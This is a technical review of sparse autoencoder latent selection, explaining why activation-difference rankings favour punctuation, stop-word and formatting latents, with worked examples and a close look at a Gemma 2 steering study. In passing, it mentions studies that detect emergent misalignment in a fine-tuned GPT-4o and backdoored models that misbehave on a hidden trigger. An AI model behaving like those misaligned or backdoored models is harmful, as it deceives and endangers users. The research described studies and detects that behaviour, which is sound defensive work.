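# Punctuation, Stop Words and Other Surface Features in Sparse Autoencoder Latent Selection

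## How latents are chosen by comparing two sets of text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned during training. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". An SAE for a large model may have millions of latents, so a researcher studying one behaviour, such as flattery or toxic language, needs a way to find the few that are related to it. The usual method is to collect text that shows the behaviour and text that does not, then keep the latents whose activity differs most between the two collections. This takes little compute and requires no further training, but it also tends to return latents for commas, common words and formatting, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

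### From tokens to latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, the model represents every token with a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and several thousand in larger models. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it.

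The separate numbers in the vector are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons at once. An SAE is an attempt to undo this mixing. It takes an activation vector $h$ with $d$ numbers and computes a much longer vector $z$ with $m$ numbers, one for each latent, then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

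$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and the bias vectors $b$. In the basic design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entry $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on that token. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$ below, is the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the decoder bias.

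The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

One term in the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The other grows with the total activation of the latents and pushes most of them to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Shu and colleagues explain that without this second term, the network could reconstruct its inputs by memorising them, without separating anything. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token (this $K$ is unrelated to the $k$ in top-k selection below). Neither design's loss includes a term for whether a latent would interest a researcher.

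In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

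Latents have no labels when training ends. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe labeling a latent by showing a language model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and others on which it is not, then asking what the first group has in common. These labels make a short list of latents readable but don't determine which latents are on it.

### The selection procedure

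*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole procedure. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users and flatter them. The researchers suspected that sycophancy depends on "addressivity", the quality language has when a speaker directs it at someone, so they needed latents that mark the presence of an addressee.

The first step is to build a contrast set, which consists of two collections of text, one with the property of interest and one without it. For one contrast, the researchers wrote the same content in the first person and in the third person, such as "I think the answer is A" and "My friend thinks the answer is A". For another, they paired each input once with an instruction to converse and once with an instruction to generate text. The inputs came from four datasets of social dialogue, trivia questions and task requests, with 500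 from each. In both of these contrasts, a language-model judge checked the model's responses, and the researchers discarded samples where the model had not behaved as the condition required.

In this study, the model then wrote a response to each input in both halves, and the SAE encoded the activation vector at every token of the response. This produced a table for each response, with a row for each token and a column for each latent.

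Texts differ in length, so the next step, pooling, reduces each column to a single number. Sun, Jun and colleagues took the mean over all output tokens. Other options are the maximum and the value at the last token. If a latent has activation 4 on one token of a twenty-token response and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.2, its maximum is 4, and its last-token value is zero unless the active token comes last. Researchers also decide which tokens to count. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or pad it to length, on the grounds that they serve structural purposes and would add noise. Templeton and colleagues had encountered the same problem in Claude 3 Sonnet, where several latents fired strongly on the start-of-sequence token.

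Next comes the subtraction. Write $\bar{z}_j(x)$ for the pooled activation of latent $j$ on text $x$, $D^+$ for the half of the contrast set that has the property and $D^-$ for the half that lacks it. The activation difference of latent $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+}\bar{z}_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-}\bar{z}_j(x)$$

where $|D^+|$ and $|D^-|$ are the numbers of texts in each half. A latent that averages 0.9 on the first half and 0.2 on the second has a difference of 0.7. One that averages 5 on both has a difference of zero, however active it is.

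Finally, the researcher sorts the latents by $\Delta_j$ and keeps the $k$ highest, which is called top-k selection. The value of $k$ varies a good deal between studies. Sun, Jun and colleagues kept only the top latent for each contrast, plus the one with the most negative difference for the opposite pole. *SteerRM* keeps ten. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) call this family of methods "widely used" in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They tried values of $k$ from 100 to 1,500 and found that steering stopped improving, or got worse, as $k$ grew. They also tested mixed sets of 100 latents, keeping the top 50 and drawing the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 such draws on the model Gemma 2 2B, some of the mixtures steered better than the top 100, which suggests that a latent's rank is at best a rough guide to how useful it is for steering.

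Some researchers rank latents by a different score. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, compare how often a latent is active instead of how strongly. Others compare two models on the same prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for the latents whose average activation rose most after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect advice, training that made the model misbehave well beyond the subject of the advice. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to a clean model and a backdoored copy, which misbehaves when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Using the same prompts removes accidental differences in the wording of the input, though the two models may still write in different styles.

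The plain version is still in ordinary use. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (November 2026) selected latents with the same formula in *Right Token, Right Time*. They averaged each latent over the tokens of a text, subtracted the average on a neutral corpus from the average on a target corpus, and kept the top k latents. Their paper studies which tokens of a response to intervene on and holds the chosen direction fixed in every comparison, so it doesn't test the selection method itself.

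### What researchers do with the chosen latents

The commonest use is steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it generates text, in order to change what it writes. With a single latent the operation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative value pushes the model away from whatever the latent represents. With several latents, Eshraghi and colleagues add up the decoder directions and rescale the sum to length one. A related technique, clamping, fixes a latent's activation at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

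In the addressivity study, steering produced a statistically significant change in sycophancy in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, but in none of 32 on the base model, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Steering random latents at the same layer and strength had no such effect, so the result depends on which latents the team picked.

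Researchers can also steer a model without an SAE, by subtracting the average raw activations on one half of a contrast set from those on the other and using the result, the mean-difference vector. They disagree about whether latents improve on this. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines, both at steering and at detecting concepts in text, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform such baselines. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, latents picked by activation difference outperformed the mean-difference vector in five of six combinations of model and task, but did worse in the sixth, which tested how Gemma 2 2B handles conflicting knowledge.

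A latent can also serve as a detector, since its activation can be monitored by anyone with access to the model. In *Persona Features*, the increase in the activation of one latent, which the paper labels "toxic persona", separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Auditors start instead from a behaviour and look for its explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers take transcripts in which a model did something worrying, look for the important latents active there, and then use those latents as probes on further transcripts. They call many of the latents they find "boring" because they respond to syntax or to the particular tokens in which the model phrased a decision. For the safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of latents.

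### Surface latents and task-relevant latents

A stop word is a very common word, such as "the", "of" or "and", that gives little information about a text's topic. A punctuation latent is one whose activation follows a punctuation mark. Punctuation latents and latents for stop words are both surface latents, which are latents whose activation can be explained by particular tokens, punctuation, fixed phrases or formatting. A task-relevant latent tracks or drives the behaviour under study, and keeps doing so when the wording changes. Cue words can make a surface latent look task-relevant, because they often accompany a behaviour without being the behaviour, as "wait" does in text where a model backtracks on its reasoning.

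Templeton and colleagues list the five most active latents on a single token, "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The most active latent was the one for the bridge itself. The second responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, the third to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the fourth to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the fifth to names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five are accurate responses to the text, but the first and fifth are useful to someone studying how the model represents famous places, while the second mostly reflects vocabulary.

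Whether a latent is superficial depends on the task. In *SteerRM*, formatting is the target. The paper concerns reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models and tend to prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain right one. Sun, Yu and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullet points, and used the pairs to find ten latents that responded to Markdown. Switching off those latents raised accuracy on the hardest part of a standard test by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. In a study of honesty whose honest examples happened to contain more bullet points, the same ten latents might rank highest, but they would be noise.

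One contrast in the addressivity study is a borderline case. It compared text in the chat template the model was trained on with the same text in other templates, so the two halves differed only in formatting. A latent that responds to the template's role markers is a surface latent by definition, but those markers are also one way a model can detect that it has an addressee. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this contrast and the first-person contrast had the same top latent. That could mean that the latent represents the addressee in general, or that both contrasts share some accidental regularity. The team repeated the selection with new contrast sets built from different cues and got the same top latents. This is good evidence that the results didn't depend on the original words, though it doesn't rule out a regularity common to the old and new sets.

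The activation difference cannot settle such cases, because it shows only that a latent was more active on one side, not whether it belongs to the task. *Persona Features* took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, out of 2.1 million, and steered the model with each one to see which produced misaligned answers. Of the ten it ended with, the strongest had ranked tenth by activation increase and the other nine between 31st and 573rd, so a researcher who kept only the top nine would have missed them all.

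## Why latents for punctuation and common words rank high

Surface latents reach the top of an activation-difference ranking for at least five reasons. Averaging over tokens favours latents that fire often. The two halves of a contrast set usually differ in wording, length and layout as well as in the behaviour under study. When researchers read only the last token of each text, that token is often a full stop. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction at every token, including trivial ones. The pressure towards sparsity may also favour latents for a fixed cue word over latents for a behaviour that people express in many ways. Only the last two reasons concern the SAE itself; the first three come from the texts and the arithmetic, so they also affect methods that don't use an SAE.

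### Averages favour latents that fire often

A contrast set might contain only texts that are 100 tokens long. In half of them the writer backtracks, abandoning one approach to try another, and in the other half the writer doesn't. Suppose the SAE has separate latents for commas, the word "wait" and backtracking. The "wait" latent is no substitute for the backtracking latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word without backtracking.

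Suppose the three latents behave as follows:

| Latent | Activation when it fires | Tokens per text, backtracking half | Tokens per text, other half | Mean, backtracking half | Mean, other half | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| "Wait" | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Backtracking | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The comma latent ranks first, even though commas appear in every text of both halves, while the backtracking latent fires in every text of one half and in none of the other. Under mean pooling, the activation difference is the latent's activation times the number of extra tokens on which it fires, divided by the length of the text. Before dividing by length, four extra commas with an activation of 8 add up to 32, while one change of course with an activation of 15 adds only 15. To rank above the comma latent, the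 backtracking latent would have to fire on three tokens per text at the same activation, or more than twice as strongly on one.

The "wait" latent and the backtracking latent each fire once per text, so the "wait" latent ranks higher only because its activation is larger. Activations of different latents have no common unit, so a value of 20 on one latent doesn't mean more of anything than a value of 15 on another.

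Frequent latents also produce differences by chance. Suppose the two halves have the same average number of commas per text, with a standard deviation of 4 commas between texts. The comma latent's mean activation then has a standard deviation of 0.32 between texts, and with 100 texts in each half, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 0.045. If only half the texts on the backtracking side contain a change of course, the backtracking latent scores 0.075. A comma latent with no real difference would exceed that score about one time in twenty. An SAE may have many latents for frequent tokens, and top-k selection picks whichever of them have large differences by chance.

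Some latents fire far more often than any comma latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts the latents that are active on more than 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of tokens. In the model it studies, the share of these latents hardly changes across layers 5 to 23 and rises in the last two layers, so switching to a different middle layer wouldn't get rid of them.

Latents for one particular punctuation mark can fire much less often. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 205 hand-picked latents, classes a full-stop detector as medium density, meaning that it fires on at most 0.5 per cent of tokens. If sentences average about twenty tokens, full stops make up about 5 per cent of a text, so this latent fires on at most one full stop in ten, presumably those in some particular context. A researcher who expects a punctuation latent to fire on every instance of its mark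 will miss some of these latents.

Taking the maximum instead of the mean removes the comma latent's advantage, since its maximum is 8 in both halves. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares the share of texts in which each latent is active, which would also give the comma latent a score of zero. Neither change removes the "wait" latent's advantage, because the word is more common in one half.

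### The two halves differ in more than the behaviour

Ideally, the two halves of a contrast set would differ only in the behaviour, but real sets differ in many other ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that step-by-step answers differ from direct answers in vocabulary and style, and that words such as "wait", "but" and "let" recur whatever the problem. In their experiments, inserting a few tokens into unrelated text activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents that the usual selection had picked for reasoning. More data doesn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces chance differences between the halves but makes a real difference in wording more certain.

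Certain subjects also tend to come with certain layouts in natural text. Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that are often active in the same documents in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They found that latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software because of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content. Latents for biography occurred with latents for lists of categories because Wikipedia articles about people end with such lists. A researcher who compared software text with biographies from this corpus would probably find latents for both question-and-answer formatting and category lists near the top of the ranking.

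Holding the questions constant doesn't entirely solve this. In another test, the same team had a model answer identical questions in different tones, so they knew the true difference between the answers. The top latents matched it fairly well: a language-model judge gave them an average score of 0.8 out of 1. But for the "organized" tone, one of the top latents was for transitions between questions and answers in educational material. Organized writing tends to have such transitions, but an organized essay without them wouldn't activate the latent.

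Sometimes the connection between a top latent and its task is hard to guess. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested latents as classifiers on 113 datasets, using the activation difference to choose which latents to try. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a headline dated from the Obama administration. The best single latent was labeled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations" and reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent evidently responded to something about how the headlines looked, but a researcher who hadn't seen its label could have mistaken it for a latent about American politics.

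A contrast set in a single language also hides whether a latent responds to a concept or to the words for it. On the task of spotting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, one latent had an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Text length also affects which latents rank high, and the effect depends on how activations are pooled. Consider a latent that fires only on the start-of-sequence token, with activation 50. Its mean is 0.5 over a text of 100 tokens and 1.0 over a text of 50 tokens, so it separates short texts from long ones without responding to any of their words. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly because it is less sensitive to length. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer text still gives every latent more chances to fire. A latent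 with a 1 per cent chance of firing on each token will be active somewhere in 39 per cent of 50-token texts and 87 per cent of 200-token texts. Since reasoning usually takes more words than a bare answer, this would favour latents unrelated to reasoning. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting all their texts into 64-token pieces.

### The last token is often a full stop

Many researchers read activations only at the last token. That token's vector can reflect the whole text, and in a prompt, the model starts its answer from that position. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, selects latents at the final token of the prompt and reports that many of the top ones capture punctuation.

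The last token is rarely a meaningful word. Ordinary prose ends in a full stop or a newline, and a chat prompt ends in the template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. If every text in both halves ends in the same token, latents for that token cancel out in the subtraction. If the endings differ, no other tokens dilute the difference. Suppose 90 per cent of the texts in one half end in a full stop, against 60 per cent in the other, and a full-stop latent fires at activation 8. Its activation difference is 2.4, more than seven times the comma latent's difference under mean pooling.

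Kantamneni and colleagues found an example of this in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One of the top three latents by activation difference separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The dataset's compilers presumably did not intend this difference, and it is not evidence of how ChatGPT writes.

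The team also trained an ordinary classifier on the model's raw activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile. It too responded most strongly to punctuation, because both methods had learned the flaw in the dataset rather than the SAE introducing it. The latent's label made the flaw easier to notice, which is a reason to read labels but not to trust the ranking.

It is less clear how much useful information the last token misses. In a comparison on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on each latent's maximum over all tokens beat a last-token classifier on raw activations 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for classifiers that read latents only at the last token. But in an experiment with biology texts on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the maximum did better on the synthetic datasets and the last token did better on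 a dataset labelled "human". So reading the last token can work well, provided that the two halves end in the same way.

### Training rewards surface detail

Even with a perfect contrast set, selection can only return latents that the SAE has learned. The reconstruction loss gives every token position the same weight, so a comma counts as much as a word central to the argument. Wang and colleagues argue that words and formatting therefore compete with meaning for the small number of latents that can be active. Their baseline SAE has 65,536 latents, of which an average of 128 can be active on a token. In a random sample of its latents, only 17.2 per cent passed their test for a high-level concept.

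Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, trace the problem to the frequency of short phrases. They found that in GPT-2 small, a vector computed from only the last three tokens is usually close to the one computed from the full text. In OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, many short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE can therefore easily remove a lot of error by devoting latents to the most common tokens and token pairs.

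Dooms and Wilhelm checked this on a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens, as the explanation predicts. They estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs, so some latents must do both. A minority of latents in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and they described these latents as semantically more interesting.

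Their proposed remedy is also a test of the explanation. They gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary and added the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The latents no longer had to encode which token it was, and the share that activated on any single token fell below 5 per cent. This is good evidence that having to reconstruct the token had produced such latents. Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, though a preliminary run on the larger Pythia 1.4B also showed better reconstruction with the table. Widening the SAE instead increased the number of latents for specific tokens in the GPT-2 SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm compared.

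### Sparsity favours a fixed cue

The penalty on active latents may cause a bias of its own. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simplified model, in which the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The unit vector $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs in reasoning, such as "wait", and $a \ge 0$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents what varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and how the writer divides the problem into steps. It lies in the space spanned by $k-1$ other unit vectors $v_2, \dots, v_k$, which are at right angles to $v_1$ and to each other. (This $k$ counts directions and is unrelated to top-k selection.) Each coordinate of $g$ along these vectors is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$. The varying part $b\,g$ therefore has an expected energy (squared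 length) of $b^2$, no matter how many directions it covers.

The SAE gets the best possible conditions. Its decoder $W$ already contains all $k$ directions, so without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct $h$ exactly. With the penalty, the latent activations $z$ are those that minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, this splits into a separate problem for each one. If $x_i$ is the coordinate of $h$ along $v_i$, the solution is

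$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

Every coordinate shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes zero. The cue has a single coordinate of size $a$, so it comes out as $a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is at least $\lambda/2$. The varying part consists of many coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, each of them gets smaller while the threshold stays where it is, and fewer and fewer clear it. The theorem puts a limit on how much energy survives:

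$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The function $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $u$ is the threshold measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.48 for $k-1 = 16$, where $u = 1$, and 0.014 for $k-1 = 100$, where $u = 2.5$. In both cases, a cue with $a = 1$ keeps 0.75 of its size, or 0.56 of its energy. The exact expected value for this model is well below the bound, at about 0.15 for 16 directions and 0.0024 for 100.

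Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations instead of using a penalty. There the cue survives at full size whenever it is among the $K$ largest coordinates, and the expected share of the varying part's energy that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

This goes to zero if $K$ stays fixed while $k$ grows, but it is much weaker at realistic sizes. The number of directions can't exceed the length of the activation vector, which is 4,096 in the baseline SAE of Wang and colleagues, where $K$ averages 128. With $k-1 = 4{,}000$ and that value of $K$, the bound allows up to 64 per cent of the energy to remain, and the expected share in the model is about 20 per cent. Such an SAE would still favour the cue, but it would keep much of the rest.

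The most important limit is the model's assumption that the behaviour has no single direction of its own. In the model, only the cue has a shared direction, and the rest of the behaviour varies from case to case. If all backtracking moved the activations along some direction, regardless of wording, the SAE could represent that direction as easily as the one for "wait", and the theorem would give no reason to expect the SAE to lose it. Whether a given behaviour has such a direction has to be tested empirically.

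The assumption also affects methods that don't use an SAE. Since $g$ averages to zero, the average activation over many reasoning texts is $a\,v_1$. If the other half of the contrast set has neither the cue nor any average activity along these directions, the mean-difference vector contains only the cue. In this model, comparing averages would lose the behaviour even if the SAE kept all of it.

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes how SAEs learn. They assume a finished, perfect dictionary and work out which activations the penalty would leave. They also distinguish the effect from feature absorption, in which a latent for a narrow concept activates in place of a latent for a broader one that includes it. They acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, none of which would look like a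 reasoning latent by itself.

### Latents for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs do not reserve most of their word latents for the most common words. They searched 3.9 million latents from SAEs for six models, looking for latents that respond to one word and its variants. They examined the 20 most strongly activating tokens for each latent and set three conditions. The second-highest activation had to be at least 30 per cent below the highest, at least 60 per cent of the 20 tokens had to be forms of one word, and the word's token had to begin with a word boundary, usually a space.

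GPT-2 Small had 364 single-token latents, 331 of them in its first layer. Of those 331, 66.5 per cent were for tokens between the 1,000th and 10,000th most frequent, compared with 26.7 per cent of the other latents in that layer. Only 5.7 per cent were for the thousand most frequent tokens, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. Cho and colleagues suggest that moderately common words are frequent enough to get their own latents, while the model handles words like "the" and "of" through their context.

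This complicates the account by Dooms and Wilhelm but doesn't overturn it. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the top thousand are 2 per cent of it, and 5.7 per cent is still nearly three times their share. The word-boundary condition also excludes most punctuation, because a comma or full stop normally follows a word without a space. Dropping that condition raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The study is therefore informative about stop words but provides little evidence about commas. For stop words, it suggests that the problem is more often a latent that responds to a common word in certain contexts, or to several words at once, than a latent dedicated to one word. Such a latent ranks high because it has so many opportunities to fire. By the same criteria, single-token latents were also rarer in bigger models, about a third as common in Gemma 2 2B as in GPT-2 Small and about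 a tenth as common in Gemma 2 9B.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether models use these latents. At every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, they subtracted a latent's contribution from the activations and measured the change in the logit of its word, the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing random latents of similar activation. In the two SAE families they compared on Gemma 2 2B, removing latents in late layers did 13 to 30 times as much direct damage to the logit as removing them in early layers. Removing them in early layers did more to disrupt the layers that followed.

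Removing a latent for a number lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for a function word, such as "of" or "and", and 0.06 for a content noun. So latents for function words do affect the model's output, and are among the more influential single-token latents. Steering with one by mistake will probably change the output, so that change isn't evidence that the latent is related to the behaviour.

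However, results for one SAE may not carry over to another. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank among the model's predictions at the same layer stayed within twice its original value after a deletion in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, which suggests that other latents made up for the loss. With GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, it did so in 62 to 71 per cent of cases. Some of the gap could come from the models themselves, but two SAE families also differed on the same model, Gemma 2 2B. They agreed on how many later layers a deletion affected in 93 per cent of matched pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in only 29 per cent for function words.

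## What the top latents turned out to be in a Gemma 2 study

Xie ran this kind of selection on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and then steered with some of the resulting latents one at a time. Xie reports punctuation latents among the top k and therefore proposes steering with only one latent. But of the 35 latents labeled in the paper's appendix, only two have labels that mention punctuation, while far more have labels about code, data and technical documents.

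### Subtracting one list from another

Each prompt in Xie's contrast sets comes in two versions. For the formatting tasks, one version is a plain request and the other adds an instruction at the end, such as "Wrap the entire output in JSON format." The requests come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. For arithmetic, the second version adds eight worked examples before the question. The selection has five steps:

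1. Run the model on both versions of every prompt and take the activation vector at the final token.
2. Encode that vector with the SAE and note the k most active latents, where k is usually 5 or 10.
3. For each version, count the prompts on which a given latent is among the top k.
4. Rank the latents by these counts, which gives one list for each version.
5. Remove from the instruction list every latent that is also on the plain list.

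A variant in the appendix sums each latent's activations over all prompts before ranking. The published lists for the formatting tasks are ranked by average activation, so they seem to come from this variant, although according to the main text the JSON latents came from the counting method.

Subtracting one list of latents from another can select different latents than ranking by activation difference. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for numerical data in structured formats had an average activation of 73.33 on plain arithmetic questions and 88.26 after the worked examples. That difference of 14.93 might well put it in a top-k selection, but Xie's method drops it because it is on both lists.

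The subtraction can also keep a redundant latent, because any latent that crosses the cutoff counts as new. Xie treats latent 7056, labeled as health terminology, as redundant because it appears on most lists whatever the instruction. But in the contrast for answering in Hindi, it ranked outside the top five without the instruction and second with it, so the subtraction kept it. Latent 5679 remained after the subtraction in all ten languages that Xie tested. It may respond to any request for a particular language, and Xie set it aside as irrelevant to producing a specific one. Finding it required a comparison between tasks, because a single pair of lists can't show that a latent recurs across languages.

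### The lowercase task

For one task, the added instruction asked for a response in English and in all lowercase letters. These are the top five latents for each version, with their labels shortened:

| Latent | Label | Average activation, plain prompt | Average activation, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1828 | API requests in code | 34.05 | 29.14 |
| 717 | Structured technical documentation | 26.05 | 13.61 |
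| 6919 | Code for retrieving data and handling errors | 16.73 | outside top five |
| 15917 | Formatted questions and responses | 15.21 | outside top five |
| 7056 | Health and wellness terminology | 13.31 | 15.71 |
| 5821 | Audio production | outside top five | 22.65 |
| 16364 | Punctuation that structures conversation | outside top five | 21.64 |

The list with the instruction is {1828, 5821, 16364, 7056, 717} and the plain list is {1828, 717, 6919, 15917, 7056}. Subtracting the second from the first leaves {5821, 16364}, the latents for audio production and punctuation.

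The three shared latents rank high because they are very active on both versions. Latents 1828 and 717 were less active with the instruction, so their activation differences are negative and the ordinary method would not have picked them. Latent 7056 rose by only 2.40. Latents 5821 and 16364 must have risen by at least 8, since they were below 13.31 on the plain prompts. On this task, an activation-difference ranking would therefore also have put the two remaining latents above the shared ones. The subtraction removes latents that are always active, which is a separate problem from punctuation, and both latents with punctuation labels in the appendix remained after it.

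Neither surviving label has an obvious connection with lowercase letters, but steering with either latent made the model answer mostly in lowercase. Without steering or the written instruction, it never did. Steering raised accuracy to 91.11 per cent with latent 5821, 92.22 per cent with latent 16364 and 95.56 per cent with the mean-difference vector. The written instruction alone reached 80.00 per cent. These percentages fit a test set of 90 prompts, which would put latent 16364 three prompts behind the mean-difference vector and one ahead of latent 5821. Neither gap is large enough to rank the methods. The 11-prompt gap between latent 16364 and the written instruction is harder to attribute to chance.

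Latent 16364 may work partly because pushing the model along its decoder direction directly discourages capitals, whatever kind of text activates the latent. Neuronpedia, the website that supplied Xie's labels, lists the tokens whose probability each decoder direction raises or lowers most. Nine of the ten tokens that latent 16364 suppresses most begin with a capital letter, including "Figure", "Type", "Class" and "Section". The site's three automatic labels for the latent disagree: punctuation that structures conversation, code snippets or error messages, and numbers followed by punctuation or list items. The latent is active on only 0.41 per cent of tokens, too few for it to respond to punctuation in general, and it may also carry information about the preceding text.

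The decoder directions also partly align with the mean-difference vector. Xie reports a cosine similarity of 0.50 between the two for lowercase, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would usually score below 0.05. Some overlap is expected, because a latent that becomes more active adds its decoder direction to the mean-difference vector. Still, the overlap means that the label "audio production" or "punctuation" was attached to a substantial part of what the model does with a lowercase instruction.

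### JSON, uppercase and word inclusion

In the JSON task, latents 5340, 720 and 7211 remained after the subtraction, and Xie describes all three as related to JSON. Steering with them gave accuracies of 43.9, 25.61 and 0 per cent. The mean-difference vector reached 97.56 per cent, and adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt reached 67.07 per cent.

Latent 720 is the clearest case of a weak latent with a fitting label. Its label mentions JSON processing, but it succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts. Latent 7211 failed completely, but it is a less convincing example because its label in the appendix, "Structured elements within technical documentation", doesn't mention JSON. Every other table gives that label to latent 717, so the appendix may have swapped the two labels. If so, the correct label for 7211 concerns programming and array structures, and doesn't mention JSON either.

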